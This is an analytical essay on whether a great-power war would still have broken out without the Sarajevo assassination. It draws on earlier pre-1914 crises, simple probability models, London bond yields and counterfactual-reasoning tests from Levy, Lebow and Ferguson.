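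Europe had many incidents, so Lebow relies on the six effects of the murders at Sarajevo. If war required all six, very few incidents could have started it. For example, if each effect had a one-in-two chance of following a serious incident, independently of the others, only one serious incident in 64 would have had all six.

But the effects were not independent, because the murder of an heir to the throne was bound to offend the emperors, challenge the empire's standing and remove a powerful man from its councils. The argument is easier to judge by considering particular incidents that might have followed.

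Albania was one likely source of another crisis. The powers had created it during the Balkan Wars, and in the spring of 1914 it had a new prince, Wilhelm of Wied. If his government had collapsed and Serbian troops had marched in, Austria-Hungary would probably have threatened war, and Russia would have found it hard to abandon Serbia. But Serbia could have withdrawn its troops without giving up its independence, and the Kaiser would not have had a murdered friend to avenge. Moltke might have welcomed a clash between Germany and Russia over Constantinople, but Austria-Hungary would have had less reason to fight.

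Another assassination would have been the crisis most like Sarajevo. But unless he was the victim, Franz Ferdinand would have been alive to argue against war, as he would in the Albanian case. His survival therefore helps Lebow's argument both by removing one trigger and by making Vienna less likely to go to war over the next. Events that could trigger a war must have been rarer than Balkan quarrels, though it is hard to believe that Sarajevo was the only one in a generation.

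### Four crises that ended peacefully

The crises that Europe survived are better evidence than hypothetical ones. *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), an exchange between scholars including Levy, Mulligan, Otte and Röhl, contains evidence for both sides. The powers settled the crises of 1905, 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13 peacefully, but they came close to war in 1912.

| Crisis | The quarrel | How it ended |
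|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | Germany challenged French plans to control Morocco. | Most of the powers sided with France at a conference in Algeciras, and Germany gave way. |
| 1908–09 | Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, and Serbia and Russia protested. | Germany demanded that Russia accept the annexation. Russia, still weak after its war with Japan, did so. |
| 1911 | Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir in Morocco to press France for compensation. | Britain backed France, and Germany settled for territory in central Africa. |
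| 1912–13 | Austria-Hungary refused to accept some of Serbia's and Montenegro's gains in the Balkan Wars. | The powers conferred in London. Serbia gave up its hope of an Adriatic port, and Montenegro gave up the town of Scutari. |

This record can be taken as a sign of resilience. Mulligan, in *First World War*, asks why the great powers stayed at peace with one another for decades after 1871 if Europe was so militarised. Governments repeatedly settled their quarrels through conferences, compensation and quiet pressure on allies. On this view, another crisis in 1915 or 1916 would probably also have ended without a general war.

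But the record can also be read as showing that peace had depended on luck and was becoming harder to keep. Each crisis ended because somebody backed down, often for reasons that would not last. Russia gave way in 1909 because it could not fight, but by 1914 its army had recovered. Germany had twice come away from Morocco with less than it wanted. The peaceful end of these crises does not show that another would have ended the same way, especially since each retreat made the next one harder to accept.

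A calculation illustrates how strongly the peaceful outcomes suggest that Europe was resilient. Suppose that each crisis had either a 5 per cent chance of ending in a great war, because Europe was resilient, or a 30 per cent chance, in which case Europe was lucky to stay at peace. Suppose too that both possibilities seem equally likely at first. The chance of four peaceful outcomes in a row is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, if the risk was 5 per cent, and 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent, if it was 30 per cent. On these assumptions, an observer in the spring of 1914 should have favoured resilience by more than three to one.

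The July crisis then ended in war, an outcome six times as likely if the chance of war per crisis was 30 per cent than if it was 5 per cent. With all five crises included, the odds are about 1.8 to one that the chance was 30 per cent and Europe had been lucky to avoid war earlier. An observer in the spring of 1914 could reasonably have felt fairly safe, having seen only the four crises that ended peacefully.

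The calculation treats the five crises as alike, as Thompson's count of disputes does, so it cannot account for Lebow's point that some were the wrong kind of catalyst for war. The chance of war may also have changed from one crisis to the next.

### What had changed by 1914

*Why 1914 but Not Before?* (Levy and Mulligan, 2021) compares the July crisis with earlier crises, which helps to narrow down the causes. In 1912, Europe already had its alliances, Germany already planned to attack France first, and Austria-Hungary was already at odds with Serbia, so none of these can explain by itself why war came in 1914 and not in 1912. Franz Ferdinand's death was one difference, and Levy and Mulligan count it as part of the explanation.

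It cannot be the whole explanation, since other things had changed as well. Russia was stronger and had resolved not to back down again. During the Balkan Wars, Austria-Hungary had lost faith in conferences. Germany had helped to restrain Austria-Hungary in 1912 but encouraged it in July 1914.

How dangerous a later crisis would have been depends on which of these changes would have lasted if the archduke had lived. Russia would have continued to rearm, and leaders in Vienna would not quickly have regained their trust in conferences. In those respects a crisis in 1915 or 1916 would have been more dangerous than the 1912 crisis. But the archduke would still have opposed war, so such a crisis would have been less dangerous than that of July 1914. Germany's attitude is harder to predict. If the assassination changed Bethmann Hollweg's mind, as Lebow suggests, he might have gone on restraining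 Austria-Hungary without it, but if Schroeder is right that Germany had in effect decided earlier in 1914 to stand by its ally, he would not have continued to restrain Vienna.

The closest thing to a test came in October 1913, when Austria-Hungary demanded that Serbia withdraw its troops from Albania. Germany backed the demand, and Franz Ferdinand was still alive. Serbia withdrew, so no government had to decide whether to go to war. German support for Austria-Hungary was not enough to cause a great war when Vienna asked for something Serbia could concede. In July 1914 the Austro-Hungarian ministers wanted Serbia to refuse their demands and wrote them accordingly. A later crisis might have ended like the one in 1913 if Vienna had still wanted a concession rather than a war.

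### Levy's objection

Levy argues that the short window counts against Lebow's argument. Russia planned to enlarge its army by 40 per cent and its officer corps by 29 per cent over four years, and the Germans expected it to finish modernizing its army and railways by 1917. German leaders knew that their position would weaken, so they would have had a strong reason to create another pretext for war while they could still hope to win.

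This objection assumes that German leaders preferred war to the peace they had. To test that assumption, Levy ranks the four main ways the July crisis could have ended. He thinks German leaders most wanted a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, then a continental war against Russia and France, then a negotiated settlement, and least of all a world war that Britain joined. Fischer and his followers put the continental war first. Historians who think the war was inadvertent put the continental war below a negotiated settlement. If they are right, Germany would have had little reason to look for a pretext.

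Levy's own ranking limits his objection, however. If German leaders dreaded a world war, a pretext was useful to them only if they also believed that Britain would stay out, at least at first. Levy's best evidence that they needed this belief in July is their reaction to losing it. On 29 July the German ambassador in London reported Grey's clear warning that Britain could not stand aside from a continental war involving France. Before dawn the next day, Bethmann Hollweg sent Vienna several urgent telegrams asking it to accept mediation and halt its army in Belgrade.

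The historian Marc Trachtenberg and the political scientist Dale Copeland dispute this account of the telegrams. Trachtenberg thinks Bethmann Hollweg was reacting to news that Russia was about to mobilize part of its army. Copeland thinks the telegrams were a charade to make Germany seem to have tried to prevent war. Levy replies to Trachtenberg that when Bethmann Hollweg first mentioned the Russian mobilization in the telegrams, he described it as far from meaning war, and that his tone changed much more sharply once he knew about Grey's warning. This is good evidence that Britain mattered more to him at that moment than the Russian mobilization, though it doesn't show whether he was sincere.

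Moltke had described the same obstacle to Conrad in May 1914, a few weeks before Sarajevo. Germany had not yet started a preventive war against Russia, he complained, because people in Germany still hoped for a British declaration of neutrality, which he was sure would never come. So in May the chief of the general staff wanted a war and already knew that Germany's prospects were getting worse, but he could not bring one about.

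A later crisis might have raised or lowered German leaders' hopes of British neutrality. Britain and Russia were falling out over Central Asia, but they were also discussing naval cooperation, and a naval agreement would have made it much harder to believe that Britain would stay out. Bethmann Hollweg had thought since the winter of 1912–13 that Britain would stand aside if Russia and France seemed to be the aggressors. Germany could not safely create that impression by itself, because a pretext that looked like its own work would have made Germany seem the aggressor.

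Levy's objection is therefore more convincing in a weaker form. As 1917 approached, German leaders would have been more tempted to exploit any crisis that arose and less willing to hold Austria-Hungary back, though they would probably not have invented a crisis themselves.

### Could Germany have waited?

Lebow can answer that German civilian leaders had refused to fight in 1905 and 1912. In 1905, Russia was losing a war against Japan and had a revolution at home. If German leaders had simply wanted to fight when they were most likely to win, they would have gone to war then.

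How much we can infer from this about 1915 or 1916 depends on why they refused. Lebow thinks they did not feel threatened enough to take the risk. If he is right, they might have decided differently by 1916, when they would probably have felt more threatened than ever. The year 1905 is also a poor guide to preventive war, because Russia's disarray gave Germany less cause to worry about the near future.

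The refusals would be better evidence if they reflected something more lasting than a calculation of risk. There is some sign of this in July 1914, when the Kaiser and the chancellor were willing to risk war only in small steps. Such men might have kept putting off the decision until the window closed.

Lebow can also point to Bethmann Hollweg's need for the Social Democrats' support. Levy notes that the party had wavered between international socialism and patriotism, so the chancellor could not count on its support. That need rules out an open German attack, and probably a war over Morocco too, but not a war that began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, since Russia would probably have mobilized and looked like the aggressor.

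Lebow's most interesting answer is that Germany did not need the Schlieffen Plan. He imagines Germany abandoning the plan and staying on the defensive in both east and west. Britain would have remained neutral because Germany would not have invaded Belgium. The French would have exhausted themselves attacking strong German positions in Alsace, as they began to do in 1914. The Germans would have beaten back the Russians in the east, as they did in 1914 with quite small forces. Germany could then have offered peace on the old borders and come out of the war stronger than before. If the generals had seen this, they would have had less reason to fear Russia's railways.

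But on Lebow's own evidence, the generals were unlikely to see it quickly. Moltke was willing to adjust the details of the plan but reluctant to consider alternatives. Some members of the general staff doubted in 1914 that Germany would win, yet they kept to the plan because they were committed to attacking. They might well have kept demanding war until the plan was plainly hopeless. The civilians had resisted the generals since 1905, but before a change of plan could make Germany safer, they would have had to keep resisting through the years when the generals had the least time left and were most desperate.

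Lebow adds that if Germany had still been at peace in 1917, its leaders might have found that they had exaggerated the danger, because France and Russia had their own reasons not to attack. This is plausible, but Germany's leaders would have learned it too late to be reassured in 1915 or 1916.

### Triggers and windows

A simple model makes it easier to see what each side has to assume. We can call a trigger suitable if it would lead to a great war while the window was open. Suppose that suitable triggers occur at random, at an average rate of r a year, and that the window lasts T years. If we divide the window into n short intervals, the chance of a suitable trigger in any one of them is about rT/n, so the chance of none in the whole window is about (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. The chance of war before the window closes is therefore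 1 − e^(−rT).

| Suitable triggers per year (r) | Length of window in years (T) | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 26 per cent |
| 0.5 | 3 | 78 per cent |
| 0.1 | 10 | 63 per cent |

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can measure r or T for Europe after 1914. But we can say which historical claims would raise or lower them.

The streetcar dispute is mostly about r, the number of suitable triggers per year. Acute crises had occurred about every two years since 1908. At that pace, r would have been 0.5 if every crisis had been a suitable trigger and 0.1 if only one in five had been. Lebow's claim that Sarajevo was special implies a low r, and Franz Ferdinand's opposition to war would have lowered it further had he lived. Thompson's entangled rivalries imply a higher r, as does Russia's refusal to back down again.

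The length of the window, T, depends mainly on when the German war plan would have become unworkable and whether the generals would then have stopped wanting war. Lebow's answer makes T about three years. Schroeder thinks the powers' rivalry would have continued until it ended in a collision, which implies a much longer window. If the window had lasted ten years, even rare triggers would have made war more likely than not.

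A window of opportunity for war can also reopen. The political scientist John Kingdon, whom Goertz and Levy quote, took the metaphor from space flight, where a crew that misses one launch window has to wait for the next. If Russia had collapsed into revolution after 1917, German generals might have seen a new chance to attack.

Levy objects that r and T are not independent. If German leaders knew the window was closing, they would have become more willing to use a crisis to start a war, so r would have risen each year. We then replace rT with the sum of the yearly rates. If the rates over three years were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, they would add up to 1.2, and the chance of war would be 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70 per cent. If r had stayed at 0.1, the chance would have been only 26 per cent. So a short window is much less reassuring if the people who might start a war know when it will close.

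Lebow once called it "extremely unlikely" that another provocation would have had the same effect as Sarajevo. If that means the chance of war within three years was below 5 per cent, suitable triggers would have to occur less than once every 58 years or so on average. That is hard to believe, given that the powers had come close to war in 1912 and Germany was growing more anxious.

Hinsley's certainty is just as hard to defend. For the chance of war within three years to reach 95 per cent, Europe would have needed about one suitable trigger a year. At that rate, the chance of getting through the six years from 1908 to 1914 without a great war would have been e^(−6), or about one in 400. Hinsley could be right only if Europe had become far more dangerous by 1914 than it was during those years. It probably had become more dangerous, but it is hard to see why the next crisis would almost certainly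 have ended in war if Franz Ferdinand had still been alive.

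## Did Europeans expect war, and what does their surprise show?

Nobody can now measure how often Europe before 1914 produced events that could start a great war, but people at the time had views about the danger. Afflerbach relies mostly on what statesmen, generals and socialists said, and all of them could have had reasons to sound calmer or more alarmed than they felt. Investors had a strong reason to judge correctly because they had money at stake. If they expected a great war, they could sell the bonds of the governments that would have to fight it.

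### Bond prices before the war

Before 1914, government bonds commonly paid a fixed sum each year. A bond's yield is that sum as a percentage of its price. When investors begin to doubt that they will be paid, they offer less for the bond, so its yield rises.

Investors thought a war would do harm. Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, quotes an 1885 article in which *The Economist* predicted that a European war would drain gold from London, lower the price of every power's bonds and probably bankrupt Russia. In 1899 the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch estimated that war would immediately cut the price of securities by 25 to 50 per cent. Few commentators doubted that bond prices would fall steeply.

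Ferguson's *Political risk and the international bond market* (2006) uses prices and editorials from the financial press to measure how strongly political events moved the London bond market, the largest in the world. Political events seemed to affect prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. Ferguson considers whether the gold standard, closer financial integration or changes in public finance could explain this, but thinks a better explanation is that national bond markets had become more separate. Even this does not explain why investors in London were so slow to see the risk of war in 1914.

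The London market could react early to the threat of war. Ferguson (2008) shows in *Earning from History?* that German bonds began to fall almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor, and that French bonds started to slide in 1935. But investors in the 1930s remembered what the last war had cost them, while those of 1914 had no such memory because the great powers of western Europe had not fought one another since 1871.

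Bond yields allow a rough estimate of the risk of war that investors saw. In the last week of June 1914, German bonds yielded 3.90 per cent and British ones 3.33 per cent, a gap of 0.57 percentage points. Suppose the whole gap was compensation for the risk of a great war, and such a war would cut German bond prices by 25 to 50 per cent, as Bloch expected, but leave British prices unchanged. An investor would break even if the yearly chance of war was between 0.57/50 and 0.57/25, or about 1 to 2 per cent. If British bonds would lose half as much as German ones, the range rises to about 2 to 5 per cent.

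This estimate is crude, because the gap had other causes too, and it would not reflect the risk of war if investors expected both countries' bonds to lose equally. But the British yield alone also limits how high investors could have thought the risk was. An investor who saw a 10 per cent chance each year of losing a quarter of his money would want about 2.5 percentage points of extra yield, which would leave less than 1 point of the British 3.33 to reward him for lending at all. So investors probably put the risk at a few per cent a year at most.

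### When prices moved in July

The yields below come from the weekly figures that Ferguson took from *The Economist*. The first row is the last before the assassination.

| Date in 1914 | Britain | France | Russia | Austria | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 3.33 | 3.59 | 4.13 | 4.71 | 3.90 |
| 10 July | 3.30 | 3.62 | 4.13 | 4.65 | 3.92 |
| 17 July | 3.29 | 3.62 | 4.13 | 4.94 | 3.92 |
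| 24 July | 3.33 | 3.69 | 4.13 | 5.00 | 3.95 |
| 31 July | 3.55 | 3.64 | 4.24 | 5.13 | 4.11 |

Nearly two weeks after the murders, the Austrian bond yield was slightly lower than before them. It then jumped in the week to 17 July, while the British yield was still falling. On 22 July, *The Times* printed on page 19 what Ferguson believes to be the first suggestion in English that the Balkan crisis might have financial consequences. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July and did not reopen until January 1915, the first such closure since its founding in 1773.

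We should not read too much into any single figure. The Russian yield did not change for eight weeks, probably because hardly anyone in London was trading that bond. In the discussion of Ferguson's paper, the economist Edward Glaeser asked for more detailed data from late June to 1 August to show whether prices had responded to particular events.

The later paper *Black Swans, Dragon Kings and Gray Rhinos* (Ferguson, 2020) gives some detail on when financiers became alarmed. The Vienna stock exchange began to slide on 13 July. In Hamburg, the banker Max Warburg started selling what he could immediately after the Sarajevo assassinations, and by 20 July the city's main banks were taking steps to prevent a panic. Ferguson suspects that Hamburg reacted early because of official hints. On 18 July the Kaiser asked that the shipping magnate Albert Ballin be told of a possible mobilization, and three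 days later the chancellor's office wrote to the Hamburg government about allocating workers in a war. Financiers in London noticed little until 27 July, when German banks began to withdraw deposits.

Investors in Austria and Germany, the two countries whose governments were planning the move against Serbia, became alarmed a week or two before those in London. This suggests that the calm in London came partly from ignorance. The German government also tried to keep investors calm. When panic broke out on the Hamburg exchange on 28 July, the Foreign Office let Warburg announce that talks between governments had already begun "with the utmost success" and would continue. Ferguson calls the statement disingenuous.

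### Later research on markets and war

*Canary in a Coal Mine* (Hanedar, Göktan and İnce, 2025) concludes from falling bond prices before 1914 that regional conflicts in Africa and the Balkans led investors to begin anticipating major wars. This challenges Ferguson, but the falls in bond prices are hard to interpret. A war in the Balkans damaged the finances of the states fighting it, so their bonds could fall even if nobody expected the great powers to join in.

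Belgian investors and managers also took war seriously. Verdickt (2020), in *The Effect of War Risk on Managerial and Investor Behavior*, studied the Brussels stock exchange before 1914, using two measures of how much the news reported on war. Share prices fell when war news increased. Companies cut their dividends, arguably to build up reserves, and delayed initial public offerings. Prices tended to recover after a threat of war but drifted further down once a war had started. Investors who sold at every threat would therefore have tended to lose money, and the obvious lesson was to hold their shares. Kießling describes statesmen learning much the same lesson from the wars they had avoided.

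Low yields may also have had little to do with war. *Financial Globalization and Emerging Market Bond Prices* examines why poorer countries could borrow so cheaply before 1914. It finds that better economic fundamentals explain part of the change but leave an important part unexplained, and it considers better protection for creditors before concluding that investors had become overconfident.

The slow reaction of German bonds in July is weak evidence too. In *Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market*, Federle, Greenwood and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 300,000 monthly bond prices from over ninety countries since 1822. They find that military threats lower the price of the threatened state's bonds but not of the threatening state's. Germany was backing a threat in July 1914, so we would expect its bonds to hold up for a while, however dangerous the crisis was. The early rise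 in Austrian yields is more striking, because Austria-Hungary was making the threat.

*Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (Chadefaux 2017), the broadest study of how well markets foresee wars, uses government bond yields to estimate the risk that contemporaries saw before every war, civil or international, between 1816 and 2007. Investors tended to underestimate the risk beforehand and then react with surprise, and they have not improved in two hundred years. If this is right, the surprise of 1914 was normal and is weak evidence that this particular war was unlikely.

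But Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño (2023) argue in *Pricing Conflict Risk* that a sudden fall in prices does not by itself prove that investors had misjudged the risk. Suppose a bond is worth 100 in peace and 70 in war, and the chance of war is 10 per cent. Its correct price is 97. If war comes, the price drops by 27 even though investors had the odds right. To find out whether investors generally get the odds right, we would also have to count the crises that ended peacefully. The economist William Nordhaus made a similar objection to Ferguson's 2008 paper, which looks only at what turned out to be major conflicts.

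### Who expected war?

Afflerbach's chapter answers Mommsen's *The topos of inevitable war in Germany in the decade before 1914* (1981), which is about the opposite commonplace. Many Germans said that war had to come, especially from about 1912. This conflicts less with the evidence from the bond market than it may seem to. A thirty-year-old who put the chance of a great war at 3 per cent a year would expect about a 60 per cent chance of one before he was sixty (1 − 0.97³⁰). He could say that war was bound to come in his lifetime and still buy government bonds, because he thought it unlikely in any given year.

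The belief that war must come could also make it more likely, by making preventive war more tempting. At the "war council" of December 1912, Moltke, the chief of the general staff, called war unavoidable and wanted it soon. It is hard to tell how far this was a forecast, because an officer who wants a war has reason to call it unavoidable. But unlike an investor, a chief of the general staff who wrongly expects war may help to cause it, so Moltke's remark is evidence of danger even if he was a poor forecaster.

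Admiral Georg von Müller, whose diary is the main source for the meeting, recorded that Moltke wanted the press to do more to make a war against Russia popular. Moltke evidently thought ordinary Germans were not yet ready for one. His complaint to Conrad in May 1914 suggests he did not think his government was ready either.

By 1914, British novelists had been describing a war with Germany for more than a decade. Erskine Childers's *The Riddle of the Sands* (1903) is about German preparations for an invasion, and Saki's *When William Came* (1913) imagines London under German rule. Readers of such books knew that a war was possible, but they had learned from them to fear a German landing on the English coast, so a murder in Bosnia was unlikely to alarm them. People may also enjoy stories about disasters they do not expect to happen.

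Officials' expectations depended on what they knew. Sir Arthur Nicolson, the most senior official at the British Foreign Office, said in May 1914 that he had not seen such calm waters since joining the office. Gold had been leaving New York throughout the summer, apparently because Russia was building up its reserves as a precaution. In Vienna and Berlin, a few dozen people knew from early July that a war with Serbia was coming and that it might spread.

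### Perceived odds and actual odds

Ferguson infers how likely the war was from how likely people thought it was. He writes that it was not a high-probability event, because "otherwise more contemporaries would have seen it coming". Its actual likelihood depended on everything that could affect it, including what most people did not know.

Ferguson does not treat other calm markets in this way. In the same paper he says that investors' calm in 2008 shows only that the world has avoided a major conflict recently, not that it will keep avoiding one. If so, investors' calm in June 1914 was also mainly a sign that Europe had been at peace. By 2020 Ferguson was describing the First World War as a matter of when rather than if, a view close to Hinsley's. Both papers agree that investors were surprised, but they reach very different conclusions about the actual danger.

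Secrecy is one reason the perceived odds of war could differ from the actual odds. In June, before anyone in Vienna had decided to attack Serbia, the risk of war depended partly on how governments would behave in a crisis, which was hard for outsiders to see. Investors did not know how firmly Russia's leaders had resolved never to back down again, or how completely the German army's plans tied a war in the east to an attack in the west. Suppose a serious crisis came every two years. Investors who thought one crisis in twenty-five would lead to a great war would put the yearly risk at 2 per cent, but if the true figure was one in five, the risk was 10 per cent. They could have been right about how often crises came and still have missed most of the danger.

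Investors may also neglect disasters that they have never experienced. Barry Eichengreen, commenting on the 2008 paper, mentions "disaster myopia", the tendency of lenders to take the risk of disaster less seriously the longer ago the last one happened. In a competitive market, cautious lenders may have to go along with the rest or lose business. John Maynard Keynes went further in 1937 and wrote that there was no scientific basis for putting any probability on a European war. He thought that people who cannot calculate the odds assume that things will stay as they are and copy the majority. On his view, prices in June 1914 may have reflected a habit of ignoring war more than a belief that it was unlikely. Keynes himself bought shares in the summer of 1914, believing that Russia and Germany would stay out of an Austro-Serbian war, and lost heavily.

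Afflerbach argues that confidence made statesmen careless, which is another reason war may have been more likely than it looked. Chadefaux similarly suggests that wars may be less likely when people predict them. Alarm in the markets can restrain a government, and on 31 July Grey used the threat of financial collapse as an argument for keeping Britain out. But the market slide in Vienna, which began ten days before the ultimatum, did not stop the Austro-Hungarian ministers from sending it. Alarm could also make war more likely, as it did among the German generals. So Europe would probably not have been much safer if more people had expected war.

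Afflerbach's defenders can reply that the people best placed to know were also surprised, and this is true of financiers in London. Lord Rothschild, who had relatives in Paris and access to the prime minister, wrote on 22 July that Serbia would probably have to "eat humble pie" unless Russia backed it. The next day he expected a settlement without war. He was well placed to learn about British policy and government debt, but to judge this crisis he needed to know that the Austro-Hungarian ministers wanted Serbia to refuse their demands, which they had carefully hidden.

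The reply works much less well for Vienna and Berlin. Berchtold and Conrad had chosen war with Serbia, so it did not surprise them. German leaders knew that the crisis might escalate but misjudged how likely that was. Their mistake is good evidence that they thought a world war unlikely, but other Europeans could not rely on that judgement, because the German leaders' own risk-taking made it wrong.

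There is fairly strong evidence that most investors and much of the public thought a great war possible but unlikely in any given year, while many officers and officials expected one eventually. How far calm prices should lower our own estimate of the danger depends on how often investors noticed danger when it was there. Suppose that, before looking at prices, we think Europe was equally likely to have been safe or in danger, and that prices would always be calm if it was safe. Calm prices would then reduce the chance that Europe was in danger from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent if investors noticed danger nine times out of ten, but only to about 41 per cent if they noticed it three times out of ten.

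The bond market in July 1914 suggests that London investors were bad at noticing the danger of war. After Germany's promise of support and the ministers' meeting in Vienna on 7 July, a great war was much more likely than it had been in June, yet ten days later the yield on British government bonds was lower than before the murders. If London prices did not reflect a crisis that was already under way, their stability in June is weak evidence of how dangerous Europe was.

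## How far counterfactual arguments can be trusted

Neither bond prices nor any other historical record can show what would have happened if Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo. Historians can only reason about it, and some think they should not try. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott called counterfactual history "a monstrous incursion of science into the world of history", and the historian E. H. Carr dismissed it as a parlour game. In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, Levy (2015) summarises the critics' complaints that writers choose their turning points arbitrarily, speculate about what followed, and tend to arrive at the history they would have liked.

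### "It would have happened anyway"

These complaints apply to claims of inevitability too. When Hinsley wrote that another crisis would soon have brought on a great war, he was describing a Europe that never existed, in which the archduke was alive and the powers were still at peace in 1915 or 1916. Like Lebow, he changed one fact and worked out what would have followed, but he reached a different conclusion.

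Levy points out that a good counterfactual in which a different leader or decision makes no difference greatly strengthens the case for inevitability. His example is Frank Harvey's study of whether Al Gore would have invaded Iraq if he had won the 2000 presidential election. A handful of disputed ballots in Florida could have made Gore president. Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, the failures of American intelligence and the state of public opinion, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war as well. If Harvey is right, a tiny change could have produced a different president without preventing the war. Likewise, Princip could easily have missed, but that does not show that peace would have lasted if he had.

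Carr himself relied on counterfactuals. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, notes that Carr described Stalin as hijacking the Bolshevik revolution, which implies that Soviet socialism would have developed differently without him. Lebow thinks that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree. Historians seldom have a document that proves why someone acted, so they infer motives from the person's goals, character and past behaviour. They would use much the same evidence to judge what Bethmann Hollweg would have done if July 1914 had been quiet. But they have less evidence for imagined events than for real ones, since Bethmann Hollweg's telegrams from the night of 29 July 1914 survive and a hypothetical crisis in 1916 left no records.

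New evidence can count against a counterfactual. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many American officials and scholars believed that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not have sent missiles to Cuba if President Kennedy had acted more firmly beforehand. According to Lebow, Soviet evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev years suggested instead that Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve, and that he sent the missiles secretly because he feared the American navy would stop the ships.

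### Six tests

In 1996 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six tests for counterfactual arguments in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, a book they edited.

| Test | What the author of the argument must do |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Specify what changes, what results and how the change leads to the result. |
| Logical consistency | Make assumptions that are compatible with the change and with one another. |
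| Historical consistency | Alter as few known facts as possible. |
| Theoretical consistency | Rely on well-supported theories about how people and states behave. |
| Statistical consistency | Respect known patterns in comparable cases. |
| Projectability | Use principles that also make correct predictions about other cases. |

We can apply them to two claims about what would have happened if Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo. The first is that there would have been no great-power war in 1914, and the second is that there would have been none before 1920.

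Both claims need to specify how the archduke survived, since Vienna would still have had a grievance if the attack had failed or if Princip had killed only the archduke's wife, a case Levy mentions. The claims are clearest if nobody attacked the archduke at all. Both are clearer than Hinsley's prediction of a war "at no distant date", which a war in 1915 or 1925 might confirm equally well.

Robert Fogel's argument about railways is a well-known example of a logically inconsistent counterfactual. He argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast without them, partly because people would have developed the motor car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars would also have been able to build railways. The 1914 claim rests on assumptions that are consistent with one another, namely that Berchtold would have continued his diplomatic campaign,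 that Franz Ferdinand would have gone on opposing war, and that Vienna would not have asked Germany for a blank cheque.

The 1920 claim is less consistent, because Lebow relies both on a Russia too strong for the German war plan to work and on a Russia too disrupted by revolution to act aggressively. He can treat these as alternative scenarios, but then each must be enough to keep the peace by itself.

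Both claims do well on historical consistency, since they start from the same small change. Levy calls this change an excellent example because the plot was more likely to fail than to succeed. He contrasts it with the question of whether the Cold War would have happened if the Soviet Union had been a democracy. Making the Soviet Union democratic by 1945 would require changing so much of its earlier history that nobody could say what democracy alone had done. Ferguson has proposed a stricter rule, that historians should consider only alternatives that people at the time considered and wrote down. Lebow objects that this would exclude every accident, including the archduke's driver keeping to the planned route.

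The theoretical test is harder to apply because, as Levy says, international relations has few established laws. Lebow goes further and calls the requirement unworkable. Most theories in the field concern things like the balance of power, and no theory of politics covers illnesses, assassinations or wrong turns. The 1914 claim needs very little theory, only the modest assumption that a government that has just chosen diplomacy will seldom go to war within weeks unless provoked. Six years of peace need more explanation, and the most relevant theory counts against them. If states become more willing to fight as they see their strength declining, Germany was becoming more dangerous.

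Some statistical evidence supports the 1914 claim. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful and failed assassination attempts, treating whether an attempt succeeded as luck. Levy reports that only the successful attempts affected the likelihood of war. This suggests that killing one person can matter, though Franz Ferdinand was an heir, not a ruler. Too few periods resemble the one before 1914 to provide comparable evidence about how often rival alliances get through six more years of crises without a war.

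The last test is whether the general principle behind each claim holds elsewhere. The 1914 claim relies on the principle that Vienna would not attack Serbia while Franz Ferdinand was there to argue against it, and this held three times in 1912 and 1913. The 1920 claim relies partly on the principle that generals stop wanting war once they no longer expect to win. Conrad is a counterexample, because he expected a hopeless battle in 1914 and wanted to fight anyway. German generals might have been more sensible, but we cannot assume that.

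The 1914 claim therefore passes fairly comfortably, while the 1920 claim is only plausible. But Levy thinks a counterfactual should also be compared with its strongest rival, which here is his own view that German leaders would have brought about a war before their chance disappeared. He calls such a development a "redirecting counterfactual", meaning one that returns history to its original course. A Spanish landing in England in 1588 is another possible example. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think Spain would almost certainly have conquered the country, but that the next Spanish king would have been too weak to hold it for long.

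Levy's prediction starts from the same small change as Lebow's and is better supported by theory. It is less well supported by other cases, since German civilian leaders had rejected wars that their generals wanted in 1905 and 1912. Levy writes that German behaviour would have led back to a world war "in all likelihood", which is more confident than this record justifies. The tests favour peace in the summer of 1914, but they do not show whether it would have lasted.

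### Which necessary conditions matter

If the 1914 claim is right, the murder of Franz Ferdinand was a necessary condition of that year's war. Goertz and Levy think historians often explain single events by necessary conditions, and they find the idea in the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume defined a cause as something regularly followed by the same effect, then added, as if it meant the same thing, that without the cause the effect would never have existed.

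These ideas are quite different. A political scientist might study hundreds of elections to find out how much already being in office usually helps a candidate. A historian of one election may want to know whether the losing candidate would have won without making a foolish remark in the last week. The general pattern helps with the historian's question but cannot settle it.

The political scientist George Downs objected that any event has an infinite number of necessary conditions. No army can fight without water or gravity, but nobody would list gravity among the causes of the First World War. Goertz and Levy call such conditions trivial because they are always present. Under their rule that rarer conditions matter more, gravity ranks last in importance.

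A little probability theory supports their rule. If a war never happens without some condition, then every year with a war is also a year with the condition. The chance of war in a given year is therefore the chance that the condition is present multiplied by the chance of war when it is present. It follows that

chance of war when the condition is present = chance of war ÷ chance of the condition.

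Suppose war breaks out in one year in a hundred. Gravity is necessary for war but present every year, so knowing about it leaves the chance of war at 1 per cent. A necessary condition present in one year in four raises the chance to 4 per cent, and one present in one year in twenty raises it to 20 per cent.

By this measure, the great powers' armies rank last among the conditions for war in 1914, since they existed every year. The Franco-Russian alliance, in place since 1894, ranks only a little higher. German support for an Austro-Hungarian war against Serbia ranks well above both, because Germany had restrained Austria-Hungary during the Balkan Wars. The murder of an heir to the throne ranks first because it was the rarest of these conditions.

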